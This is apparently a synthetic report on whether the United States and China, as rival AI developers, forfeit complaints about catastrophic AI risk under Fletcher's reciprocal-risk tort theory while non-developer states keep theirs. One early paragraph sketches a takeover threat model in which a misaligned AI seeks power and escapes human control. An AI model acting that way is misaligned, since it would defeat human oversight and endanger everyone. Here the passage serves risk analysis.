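# Mutual risk between states that race to build advanced AI, and the complaints of states that do not

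## The states, the risk and the question

Tort law decides who pays when one person's conduct injures another, and the answer can depend on whether the injured person was creating a similar danger. Two pilots flying in the same airspace endanger each other, because either could cause a collision that kills the other. A family in a house under the flight path endangers neither pilot, though either aircraft could fall on the house. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) used cases like these to argue that people who expose each other to roughly the same risk (a reciprocal risk) have no claim over it, while someone who bears a risk well beyond any he imposes in return (a nonreciprocal risk) does have a claim.

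A similar contrast arises between states over artificial intelligence. The United States and China are competing to build the most capable systems, and each has reason to fear what the other might build. Most other states are not building such systems, but a bad enough outcome would harm them too. If the two powers are like the two pilots, perhaps neither can fairly complain about the danger the other creates. That reasoning would not rule out a complaint from the other states if they are like the family in the house, though both comparisons can be disputed.

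This report treats states as the parties, although companies do nearly all of the building, because states can permit, forbid or subsidize what companies do on their territory. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, industry produced 91.6% of the notable AI models of 2025, led by OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11). A developer state is one where companies build the most capable systems with the state's permission or support. A non-developer state has no AI near that level and so adds little or nothing to the catastrophic risk.

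### Who builds frontier AI

The United States and China produce far more notable AI models than any other country. Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 in 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with 5. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. These counts are rough because the underlying dataset is selected by hand and is not a complete list. A model can qualify through historical significance or heavy citation as well as state-of-the-art performance. It also counts for a country if even one author works at an institution there, so some models count for more than one country. South Korea's five models are not enough by themselves to make it a third contender.

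Computing power is probably the better guide, because training a frontier system takes enormous numbers of specialized chips. It is also more concentrated. *Geopolitics of AI*, a tracker from the research organization Epoch AI, estimated in October 2026 from customs records that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, a figure that also appears in Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026). The writer Dror Poleg finds that, in the database he uses, the two leaders account for almost all the computing power that went into training frontier models.

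The United Kingdom, Germany and Japan once mattered in high-performance computing, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes their roles as marginal. It also cautions that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since customers can rent many of these systems remotely. Remote access could in principle help states with few chips of their own, but American companies own most of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so they may still control a good deal of the hardware outside the United States. Counts of data centers are a poor measure of computing power because they ignore size. In Stanford HAI's figures, Germany (529) and the United Kingdom (523) each have more data centers than China (449).

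Researchers are concentrated in much the same way. Newsroom America reports that the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, looked at over 10,000 researchers with papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, and found that three-quarters of them worked for employers in the United States or China. Vashistha (2026) concludes in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI or how governments oversee it.

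### Directed risk and common risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes a very large number of deaths or a comparable loss, up to human extinction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, put the threshold at 100 million deaths or something of similar moral weight. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that act on their own over long periods and match the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They list five routes to catastrophe, which differ in whom they threaten.

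One route is takeover by a misaligned system, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Developers may fail to give a very capable system the goals they want it to have. Because power and resources are useful for almost any goal, the system may seek them. If it is also more capable than the people trying to stop it, it may succeed, and humanity would lose control of its future. This is a common risk, because a system built in California that went wrong in this way would threaten Californians as much as anyone in Shanghai or Nairobi.

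A directed risk falls on a particular rival. For example, American AI might become good enough to disable China's defenses, or Chinese AI good enough to disable America's. The rival could suffer even if the system did what its owners wanted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss this risk in terms of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate the world. They doubt that building AGI first would bring such a lead.

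The distinction matters because the pilots, who each threaten the other, fit directed risk much better than common risk. With common risk, each developer state adds to a single danger to everybody, including its rival. Some directed risks also endanger other states. If a state believed that its adversary was about to gain a decisive advantage, it might attack first, and the war could kill people in many other countries. A state that could overpower its main rival could presumably overpower weaker states too.

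There is no agreement on how likely any of this is. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, counts loss of human control among the technology's two major risks, along with an excessive concentration of power. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, a review that over 100 experts helped to shape, judge that some risks at the frontier already cause documented harm, while others are more uncertain but could be severe. A more skeptical opinion piece in the Indian business daily Mint, *America versus China*, argues that much of the talk of doom assumes AI that does not yet exist, that people using AI against one another is the more immediate worry, and that the companies' warnings may help their valuations.

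The skeptics' point about present systems has some force, but the argument about complaints can still hold if catastrophe is unlikely or distant, as long as the chance is large enough to be worth objecting to. For illustration, a 1% chance of 100 million deaths is a million deaths in expectation, which few people would call negligible. If the chance were zero or close to it, the pilots and the family would have nothing to argue about.

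### What a complaint is

A complaint is one party's claim that another wrongs it, here by exposing it to a risk, whether or not harm follows. The claim is primarily moral. Whether a court would hear it and what it would entitle the complaining state to are separate questions.

A complaint about being exposed to a risk can make sense even if no harm has happened yet. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) starts from residents of Chandler, Arizona, who objected in 2018 to trials of self-driving cars on their streets. One couple's ten-year-old son had nearly been hit. The cars did the family no physical harm, but his mother still protested: "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test."

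Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss several philosophers' explanations of why imposing a risk on someone can be wrong. Aaron James appeals to each person's interest in controlling the dangers he faces. Rahul Kumar holds that a drunk driver breaks a legitimate expectation that drivers will keep the risk within acceptable limits. John Oberdiek likens an imposed risk to a death trap laid in someone's path, which leaves that person with fewer safe options even if he never steps into it. Maheshwari and Nyholm themselves argue that the wrong lies in domination, where one party can decide at its own discretion how much danger another must live with, and the other can neither avoid the decision nor contest it. For simplicity they write mainly about individuals, but they mean the account to extend to groups and institutions. It fits a non-developer state fairly well, since that state depends on choices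 in Washington and Beijing over which it has little influence.

The main doubt about complaints about risk is that a risk that passes without harm seems to leave nobody worse off. Philosophers often use the case of a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping friend. The chamber is empty, and the friend never finds out. One can condemn the man and still ask what the friend has lost. Those who defend complaints about risk reply that a wrong does not require a loss, because it lies in how one person treats another. This reply is reasonable, but it will persuade only those who already accept that one person can wrong another without leaving him worse off.

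Almost everything people do raises somebody's chance of injury, and hardly anyone believes that an ordinary drive to work wrongs every pedestrian on the way. So an account of complaints also has to say which risks count. Kumar's "acceptable limits" is one way to sort them. Another is to set aside the risks that people impose on each other equally, as the two pilots do.

Catastrophic AI risk gives a further reason to consider exposure to the risk rather than wait for the harm. A complaint about human extinction is useful only beforehand, because afterwards there would be no claimant, defendant or court.

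### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs:

1. Parties who impose like risks on each other have no complaint against each other about those risks.
2. The leading AI powers, the United States and China, impose like risks on each other.
3. So neither has a complaint against the other about those risks.
4. Non-developer states impose no such risk on the leading powers.
5. So their complaint against the leading powers stands.

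Step 1 is a moral principle that philosophers and lawyers dispute. A's wrong to B may not cancel B's wrong to A, in which case both wrongs remain. For example, two drunk drivers who speed toward each other create matching risks, but it is not obvious that each loses the right to object to the other. The principle also began as a rule about compensation after an accident, so applying it to exposure to risk alone requires a separate argument.

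Step 2 is partly a matter of fact. Kumari notes that President Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins", which suggests that at least one of the two governments believes in a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, writing in 2025, did not think that a race to AGI was under way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* presents evidence that technology companies have promoted the idea in pursuit of contracts and looser regulation, and that it may misrepresent China's priorities. Whether there is a race matters less than it first appears, because two states can endanger each other without racing. It is harder to settle whether the risks are alike. The United States has about seven times China's share of computing power, yet its best model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026 by the measure in Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), so the answer may depend on what one compares.

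Step 3 follows if steps 1 and 2 hold. But it concerns states, and leaves open whether a government that joins the race also gives up the complaints of its citizens, many of whom had no part in the decision.

Step 4 is the least disputed, though there are some awkward cases. According to Stanford HAI, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, are among the three leading makers of the memory those chips need. Taiwan and South Korea are far behind the two leaders in building models, but these systems could hardly exist without their factories. A state with no part in the supply chain has a clearer case than either of them.

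Step 5 does not follow from steps 1 and 4. Step 1 gives one way to lose a complaint, but there may be others, so showing that non-developer states have not lost their complaint in that way does not show that they still have it. The leading powers might say that their rival's actions left them no choice, or that everyone stands to gain from the technology. Step 5 follows only if we add that exposure to a serious risk grounds a complaint unless something defeats it, and that neither these replies nor anything else defeats it here.

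## When mutual risks cancel: the idea from tort law

The principle that people who impose similar risks on each other have no complaint about them comes from a debate over who should pay for accidents. In 1972, American legal scholars mostly asked which liability rules would do society the most good, for example by deterring accidents or spreading their costs. Fletcher thought they were neglecting an older question: whether it is fair for a particular victim to bear the loss. He wanted judges to answer it by looking only at the two parties before them. Fletcher (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, a short look back at his 1972 article, called the theory Kantian because it rests on the parties' rights rather than the social effects of a decision.

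He divides a lawsuit into two questions. The first is whether the victim has a right to recover his loss, which depends on whether the risks were reciprocal. The second is whether it is fair to make this defendant pay, which it may not be if the defendant has an excuse, such as having acted under compulsion. An excuse spares the defendant but leaves the victim's right intact, whereas the victim of a reciprocal risk never had that right.

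### The test and its cases

Under Fletcher's test, a victim can recover when the risk that injured him was "greater in degree and different in order" from those he imposed on the defendant. Fletcher's own examples don't always meet both conditions. He counts the risk from a careless driver as nonreciprocal, even though a careful driver creates the same kind of risk, only less of it. In the two cases he examines most closely, the difference is in the kind of risk.

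The House of Lords decided the first, *Rylands v. Fletcher*, in 1868. A landowner had hired independent contractors to build a reservoir, and its water broke into an abandoned mine shaft and flooded the coal mine next door. (The Fletcher in the case name ran the mine and is not the scholar.) The contractors had been careless, but because they were independent, the landowner was not liable for their negligence. The Lords still held him liable for the damage. In the lower court, the judge Colin Blackburn had stressed that the water would naturally do harm if it escaped. Lord Cairns, in the House of Lords, called the reservoir a "non-natural" use of the land.

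Fletcher rejects Blackburn's reason because it would also cover water in a pipe or fire in a fireplace. He thinks Cairns came closer. The neighbors were miners, and the reservoir exposed them to a danger they were not used to and would not have accepted as part of their way of life.

Fletcher then imagines the same reservoir in textile country, among many mills, dams and other reservoirs. Every owner there could flood the others, and Fletcher would have each owner bear their own losses. Making the owner whose dam burst pay would only replace the risk of losing one's own property with the risk of having to pay for someone else's.

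The second case, *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, came before the Minnesota Supreme Court in 1910. During a two-day storm, a captain kept his ship tied to another man's dock, and the ship did $500 of damage to it. The court agreed that putting to sea would have been foolhardy, but it still made the shipowner pay, because he had saved his ship at the dock owner's expense. Fletcher thinks the shipowner was liable because the ship endangered the dock in a way that the dock did not endanger the ship. If two ships had been tied to the same buoy, each could have scraped the other, and he thinks neither owner should recover without showing that the other was at fault. He admits in a footnote that the case is "not entirely apt", because shipowners and dock owners normally do business with each other and could settle such costs in advance.

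The law on aircraft fits the idea better. According to a draft of the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, owners and pilots were liable for damage on the ground even if they had taken every care. After a midair collision, though, a flyer could recover damages from the other only by showing negligence. Similarly, the keeper of a wild animal is liable for the harm it does even if he was careful, but the owner of an ordinary pet usually is not. Fletcher's examples of wild animals include a coyote and an escaped circus elephant. Most households have pets, children or friends who create some risk for the neighbors, and Fletcher says that these risks offset each other "as a class", without comparing one household's pet with another's.

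Fletcher extends the idea to carelessness. Drivers who take normal care impose about the same risk on one another, so an accident between two of them gives neither a claim. A driver who speeds imposes more risk on the others than they impose on him, and he becomes liable. If the victim was speeding too, the risks match again and his claim fails. Fletcher concedes that this does not explain every case in which courts reject a careless victim's claim. A rider who does not look where he is going may endanger only himself, and if he loses his case, it must be for some other reason. Under the principle of reciprocity, a reckless victim loses his claim only if he endangered the other party.

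Deliberate attacks fit Fletcher's theory most awkwardly. He describes an assault as a rapid increase in risk, aimed at a specific victim, that stands out from everyday danger. It seems strange to say that hitting someone is wrong because of the risk of hitting him. In *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, Hurd (2003), who admires Fletcher's article but rejects its thesis, marveled that he appeared to be serious.

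### Equal security and waiver

Fletcher gives two reasons why reciprocal risks should cancel. The first is that each of us has a right to the maximum security compatible with a like security for everyone else. He models this right on the philosopher John Rawls's principle that each person should have the most extensive liberty compatible with a like liberty for all. We all have to put up with the background risks we all create, but nobody should suffer harm from an additional risk without compensation. Two pilots have lost about the same amount of security to each other, so each still has his share, but the family in the house has less than its share.

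His second reason is what he calls a "strategy of waiver". A pilot has given up some of his security to fly, and a court can point to that choice when it denies him compensation for a risk he also imposes. The court reads the waiver into his conduct, although he has signed nothing and may never have thought about it.

The two reasons usually lead to the same result, but not always. A woman who drives because she has no other way to reach her job imposes as much risk as she bears, so equal security gives her no claim against another careful driver, but it is less plausible that she has waived anything. The reverse is true of a cyclist who chooses to ride among trucks for pleasure. He has arguably accepted the danger, but the risks are unequal because he is far more likely to be killed by a truck than to kill its driver.

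The word "maximum" also raises a problem. Two neighbors who store dynamite against a shared wall have equal security but not maximum security, because both would be much safer if they moved it. This problem hardly arises in Fletcher's main examples, because most people think that careful driving and flying are worth the danger. When it is in doubt whether an activity is worth the danger, equal exposure does not show that either party should have to accept it.

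### The rival approach: costs and benefits

Fletcher contrasts his theory with what he calls the paradigm of reasonableness, which he thought still dominated American courts. Under that paradigm, a risk is acceptable if its benefits to the community outweigh its harms, and someone injured by an acceptable risk has no claim. Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. A defendant who skips a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident without it (P) times the loss if the accident happens (L). Suppose a railroad could spend $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $50,000 fire. The expected loss is $50, so the railroad is not negligent if it skips the precaution, and a farmer whose barn burns down is not compensated.

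The two approaches often lead to the same result. If two careful drivers collide, Fletcher would deny liability because each endangered the other equally, and a follower of Hand would deny it because ordinary driving is useful. The results differ when a useful activity endangers people who pose no similar risk in return. Fletcher's examples include a streetcar that occasionally jumps the tracks, a policeman who fires at a fleeing criminal near bystanders, and a company that floats logs downriver and may flood the crops along the bank. A court weighing costs and benefits might decide that all three risks are worth running and leave the injured to bear their own losses. Fletcher asks why the lumber industry should prosper at the farmers' expense. He would usually let the logging continue and make the company pay.

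Hurd points out that the disagreement can also go in the opposite direction. Speeding on California freeways may do more harm than good, but if nearly everyone there speeds, the risks are symmetrical and Fletcher's test provides no ground for liability. This result is unattractive, and it arises because the test does not depend on whether anyone had a good reason to create the risk.

Fletcher thought courts had moved from his approach to the cost-benefit one in the nineteenth century. He considered *Brown v. Kendall* (1850) pivotal, a case in which a Massachusetts man trying to separate two fighting dogs with a stick hit a bystander in the eye. By 1986 he considered this history his real contribution, though other scholars mostly cited his theory of liability.

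### Communities of risk

Whether a risk is reciprocal depends on the group one has in mind. Fletcher calls such a group a community of risk, and some of these communities lie inside others. The risk from keeping a pet is reciprocal across the whole community. The risk from driving is reciprocal among people who drive normally, but not between drivers and pedestrians. He adds that negligent driving "might be reciprocal" within the narrower community of negligent drivers. Within any community of reciprocal risk, he argues, those who cause damage should not be liable.

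Fletcher's remark appears to imply that two drunk drivers who speed toward each other cannot recover from one another, although the sober driver they pass on the way could recover from both. Some people will find that fair, but if careless drivers can form a community, it is hard to see why arsonists who burn each other's barns could not. At some point, the grouping looks like a way to excuse whatever people do to one another.

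Fletcher concedes that he has no precise way to draw these groups. He does not know how many people must take part before a risk counts as mutual, and asks whether everyone in a farming district must dust crops from the air or only half. A person who dusts no crops may do something else that is just as dangerous, so Fletcher sees a problem with treating the risk as nonreciprocal for anyone who does not take part, a rule that would suit a state with no AI industry very well.

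This raises the question of which risks are of the same kind. A dog and a cat seem close enough, but Fletcher is less sure about a car and a bicycle, or about one man who plays baseball in the street and another who hunts quail in the woods behind his house. One could group baseballs, arrows and bullets as objects people send through the air for sport. He says choosing the right level of generality takes judgment and involves metaphor. He suspects this is partly why modern lawyers prefer to count costs and benefits, since people in a complex society belong to many overlapping groups and no longer all do much the same things.

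Timing is another problem. Suppose a motorist hits a man who is walking to his own parked car. The risk looks nonreciprocal because the man is a pedestrian at that moment, but two minutes later he would have been driving too and the risk would have been mutual. Fletcher mentions the risk pool, which the legal theorist Charles Fried proposed in 1970. Fried treats risks that occur at different times as offsetting, so the man's own driving on other days could count against him. Another difficult case is an ambulance that hits a pedestrian while racing to rescue another injured pedestrian. Pedestrians as a class may gain from fast ambulances, even though the one who was hit did not. Fletcher says only that these cases need more thought. He later wrote that he had acknowledged some of the article's difficulties in a 1983 paper.

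### The critics

Economically minded scholars, including Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner, soon questioned whether the theory was coherent. Hurd called it "descriptively implausible, normatively unattractive, and ultimately conceptually incoherent".

Hurd first argues that equal security depends on the risk itself, not on whether an accident happens. A man who keeps an ocelot makes his neighbors less secure from the day he brings it home, so on Fletcher's logic he should owe them something from that day, even if it never bites anyone. People would pay a tax on the risks they create, and the proceeds would go to those who bear more than their share. Tort law doesn't work this way, because a plaintiff has to show harm. Hurd adds that such a scheme would be hopeless to administer. To decide whether a pit bull poses a nonreciprocal risk to a neighbor whose only pets are goldfish, an official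 would also have to consider the neighbor's tractor, pond and store of poison.

Hurd's conceptual argument starts from the nature of probability. If the laws of physics determine what will happen, a bullet that misses was never going to hit, and calling it risky only describes what somebody did not know. So a comparison of risks has to specify whose knowledge counts. It can hardly be the defendant's alone or the plaintiff's alone, and Hurd sees no moral reason to judge either of them by what a third observer would have known. This argument seems the weaker part of her case, because courts and insurers can judge risks on the evidence reasonably available at the time without settling whether the universe is deterministic.

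The stronger part of Hurd's objection concerns how to sort risks into kinds. If one neighbor keeps an ocelot and another hangs heavy safes over the sidewalk, both create "risks from above", since ocelots pounce from high places. But golfers and people who keep pigeons also create risks from above. Hurd sees no principled way to choose between such descriptions, and notes that Fletcher made much the same point without giving up the theory. Her objection is strongest against the phrase "different in order". It has less force when two parties threaten each other with the same harm by similar means, as two pilots do, because most reasonable descriptions will then group the risks together.

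Hurd's last argument is moral. If a safe hangs over a man's head but never falls, and he never learns of it, she thinks his life has gone no worse. Whoever hung it may be blameworthy, and perhaps the criminal law should punish him, but she holds that he has not wronged the man underneath. Anyone who thinks the sleeping friend in the Russian roulette case has a complaint will disagree. If she is right, the consequences go well beyond Fletcher's theory, because no state would have a complaint about AI before a catastrophe, not even the states that build none.

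Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, focuses more on why comparing risks should matter than on whether it can be done. He considers whether fairness, standing or causation could support the principle and finds no compelling rationale. He also argues from cases that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity.

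Avoidability does seem to fill a gap that Fletcher left. A man who ignores warning signs and eats his lunch beside a quarry where workers are blasting poses no danger to them, so the risk is nonreciprocal and Fletcher's principle gives him a right to recover if he is hurt. But he could have eaten somewhere else, and most people would think that matters to his claim. The family under the flight path is different because they can do little about a falling aircraft, and the airline probably gains more from the flight than they do. Slavny's considerations and Fletcher's principle both support the family's claim, so it is difficult to tell which makes it seem so strong.

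### Keating's defense of reciprocity

Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice in the Tort Law of Accidents*, had earlier offered the kind of rationale that Slavny finds inadequate. He asks what terms free and equal people would agree on to govern dangerous but useful activities. Everyone has an interest in liberty because they might injure others, and in security because they might be injured themselves. If people impose risks on each other that are equal in probability and gravity, each gives up the same amount of security and gains the same amount of liberty, so nobody can object that the terms favor someone else.

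Keating attaches conditions that Fletcher does not. The risks must be reasonable, meaning that the freedom to impose them is worth more to each person than the security he loses, and the parties must have equally good reasons for imposing them. These conditions exclude the dynamite case, because equal danger does not put two neighbors on fair terms if they gain little from storing it against the wall. They also exclude the community of negligent drivers, because Keating regards a negligent risk as a failure to respect the victim's security, even if the victim was careless too.

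Keating also explains why nonreciprocal risks are unfair even when they are worth running. Trucks carry large quantities of gasoline on public roads, and occasionally one explodes. Nearly everyone benefits from having gasoline delivered, but hardly anyone will ever want to haul it, so being free to haul it does little to compensate them for the danger. Keating would allow the trucks but make their operators pay for any harm they cause, even if they had taken every care.

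Keating's support for reciprocity has limits, because he thinks a fair distribution of harm matters more than a fair distribution of risk. Neighbors who burn weeds and empty cesspools annoy each other about equally over the years, so they can live and let live. Drivers share the risk of a crash fairly evenly, but a crash ruins one person's life and spares the rest. Keating thinks fairness requires spreading that loss among the people who benefit from driving, if insurance can do so. Where nobody can insure against liability, making the injurer pay would move a crushing loss from one unlucky person to another, so Fletcher's rule becomes reasonable again.

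Fletcher had resisted this kind of argument because he thought that spreading losses was a matter of distributive justice, which depends on who people are and what they can afford, while tort law should consider what they have done. Keating (1997), in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, replies that a business which profits from a risk should pay for it because of what it has done. Zipursky (2004), in *Rawls in Tort Theory*, explains the point through the separateness of persons, which means that other people's savings do not make up for the victim's loss. He also agrees with Keating that Fletcher and Fried are forerunners of this view. Slavny (2024), in *Varieties of Consequentialism and Deontology in Theories of Tort Law*, accepts some of Keating's claims but has reservations about his case for making careful injurers pay.

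### From accidents to states

Fletcher's theory is about who must pay after an accident between individuals. Applying it to states that have not yet harmed each other requires several assumptions. One is that a risk can wrong someone before it does any damage. The right to equal security allows for this, since a person can be less secure than his neighbors without ever getting hurt. Hurd sees it as a problem that Fletcher's logic would hold people responsible for risks that never cause harm. It probably is a problem for a theory of existing tort law, but a complaint about AI depends on holding states responsible for such risks.

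Courts have occasionally treated risk as a harm in itself. Hurd discusses *Herskovits*, in which a Washington court allowed a wrongful-death claim over a late cancer diagnosis even though the patient would probably have died within five years anyway. She thinks the court was in effect imposing liability for the lost chance of survival, and she criticizes the decision for that. Keating cites a 1995 ruling that exposure to radiation above a regulatory limit is a harm whether or not illness follows. He calls such cases exceptional.

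Fletcher's remark about replacing one risk with another applies only after the damage is done, when the only issue is who pays. Before then, a complaint can be a demand that the other side reduce the danger, and if both sides do so, both are safer. Two reservoir owners may gain nothing on average from the right to sue each other, but they gain a good deal if both strengthen their dams. So if two states' complaints offset each other before any damage is done, the reason must be equal security or waiver.

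Neither the waiver argument nor the idea of equal security was designed for states. A pilot who takes off risks his own life, but a government that permits a dangerous AI project risks its citizens' lives, so the waiver argument works only if a government can give up its citizens' security on their behalf. Equal security does not depend on consent, but Fletcher describes it as a right of individuals. To apply it to states, one must either treat a state as having security of its own or compare the security of the people in one country with that of the people in the other.

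The last assumption is about how serious the risk can be. Fletcher's offset applies to grave risks as well as minor ones, so two states that threatened each other with catastrophe could lose their complaints as easily as two ballplayers. On Keating's account, they would lose them only if each had a good enough reason to impose the danger. His version is probably the better one to extend to states, because it explains why equal exposure should matter at all. But it narrows the first step of the argument, because two states imposing unreasonable risks on each other would keep their complaints even if the risks matched.

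## Measuring who endangers whom

Fletcher gave no method for calculating whether two risks match, and with pets and cars he hardly needed one. Two national AI programs are harder to compare by eye. One way to turn his principle into a procedure has four steps:

1. List what each state does that creates the risk, such as training frontier models, releasing them or building them into weapons.
2. Estimate how much risk each state's activity imposes on each other state.
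3. Check whether the risks are of the same kind, since only like risks can offset.
4. Subtract. If A imposes more on B than B imposes on A, B keeps a complaint about the difference.

The last step departs from Fletcher, who would make a speeding driver who hits a careful one pay for the whole injury, even though part of the risk was the ordinary risk that all drivers impose. A complaint about exposure to risk alone can more easily be a matter of degree, because a state that imposes slightly more danger than its rival does has presumably wronged that rival only slightly.

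### An invented example

Suppose State A's AI program has a 2% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that strikes everyone, State B's has a 1% chance, and State C has no program. These figures are invented, and the real ones might be far higher or lower.

If the two programs fail independently, the chance that neither causes a catastrophe in a given year is 0.98 × 0.99, or 97.02%. So all three states face a risk of 2.98% a year, or about 26% over ten years. The yearly figure is slightly under 3% because both programs might fail in the same year.

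| State | Risk from the others | Risk it imposes on each other state | Complaint after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2% | None |
| B | 2% | 1% | 1 point against A |
| C | 2.98% | 0% | 2 points against A and 1 against B |

C's complaints don't shrink at all, because C imposes nothing that A or B could set against them.

The procedure leaves out the risk that each state imposes on itself, since that risk does not excuse the risk it imposes on others. Customers in a fireworks store can object to a man who smokes there, even though he endangers himself as much as he endangers them. All three states face the same total danger and differ only in how much of it comes from other states. If one read Fletcher's right to equal security as a right to be in no more danger than one's neighbors, C would therefore have nothing to complain about.

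The comparison also depends on whether one counts the risk to each person or the expected number of deaths. Suppose B has four times as many people as A, and each state's program carries a 1% risk of killing everyone in both. Each person in B faces the same risk from A as each person in A faces from B, so the complaints offset each other. But A imposes four times as many expected deaths on B as B imposes on A. Fletcher describes security as a right of individuals, which favors counting the risk to each person. Counting deaths also seems unfair, because it would let a populous state impose more risk on each person in a small state than its own people had to accept in return.

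Suppose that A and B each carry a 2% risk a year. The joint risk is 3.96%, and the difference between their risks is zero. If each carries a 20% risk, the joint risk rises to 36% and C's complaint grows from 3.96 points to 36, but the difference is still zero. Subtraction measures only how unequal the two risks are, so whether equal risks are fair at such levels is a separate question.

Subtraction also has the odd side effect of removing a state's complaint when that state becomes more dangerous. In the original example, B's complaint would disappear if A made its own program safer, but it would also disappear if B let its own risk rise to 2%, which would put everyone in more danger.

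### Directed and mixed risks

The example so far involves a common risk. When risks are directed at particular states, C can be safer than the two rivals. Suppose that each year A's AI creates a 3% chance of an attack that devastates B, B's AI creates the same risk for A, and each program has a 0.5% chance of drawing C into a war. A and B impose the same risk on each other, so their complaints offset. C faces a total risk of just under 1%, about a third of what each rival faces, but imposes none in return. C therefore has the only remaining complaints, even though it is in the least danger.

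Real programs probably create both kinds of risk. Suppose A's program carries a 2% common risk and a 1% risk directed at B, while B's carries a 1% common risk and a 2% risk directed at A. If the two kinds are combined, each state imposes a 2.98% risk on the other, and neither has a complaint against the other. If they are counted separately, B can complain that A's common risk is one percentage point higher than its own, and A can complain that B's directed risk is one point higher than its own.

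It seems better to measure common risk and directed risk separately, because the complaints about them call for different changes. B wants A to keep better control of its systems, and A wants B to stop preparing to attack it. Both demands look reasonable, and neither is a reason to dismiss the other. There is still some case for combining the two risks, since a person in B who dies has lost as much either way. With either method, C can still complain about the common risk and any directed risk that reaches it.

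### Choosing the description

Hurd objected that almost any two risks are alike under some description, and AI programs illustrate her point. Suppose that state A builds the most capable models, blocks dangerous requests and keeps its model weights private. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. State B builds somewhat weaker models with few safeguards and lets anyone download the weights. Both armies use AI, so the programs are alike if described as military uses of AI, but not if the description includes their safeguards or who can get the weights.

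| Description | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI development | Yes | Yes | The programs match |
| Unsafeguarded AI development | No | Yes | A keeps a complaint |
| Training models more capable than any before | Yes | No | B keeps a complaint |
| Military AI | Yes | Yes | The military parts match |

Each government would prefer the description that suits it, but some descriptions are better than others. "Unsafeguarded AI development" is a poor one, because safeguards make misuse less likely but don't change what the misuse would be. Missing safeguards should therefore raise the estimate in step 2, but they don't show that the risks differ in kind. "AI development" is too broad, because it covers both software that reads X-rays and software that hacks into power stations.

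It is probably best to group risks by the harm and how it would reach people, because that leaves less room for choice in how to group them. Examples include loss of control over a system and criminals using a model for cyberattacks.

The category "military AI" meets this standard reasonably well for directed risks, but it is hard to apply. In a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often work in the same way. To tell them apart, inspectors would need access to a state's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that would make military systems recognizable. Without such standards, an outsider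 comparing two states' military programs may not be able to tell which systems to count.

### The United States and China

Both states have companies that train highly capable models, and a loss of control over either country's models would threaten the same people in much the same way, so the two states probably pass the same-kind test for common risk. It is harder to say how much risk each creates.

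More capable models can probably do more damage, so capability is one clue to which states pose the most danger. By Epoch AI's own index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put the gap between US and Chinese models at about eight months. It treated models like students and benchmark tasks like exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success on the task rises with θ − δ. CAISI estimated these values from the test results and found that DeepSeek's model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

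On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, its model appeared to match American models that were only two months old. Some of the difference between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's comes from the choice of tasks. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek's model scored 97% on one mathematics test, close to the 100% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% at rewriting software tools in another programming language.

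Other estimates of the gap also vary. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute put China's leading open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that the gap could reach nine months under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's output). The Decoder cautions that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index shows a fairly steady gap while CAISI's shows a widening one. On Stanford HAI's measure, the two countries were almost level by March 2026. In May 2023 the gap was at least 17.5 percentage points, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

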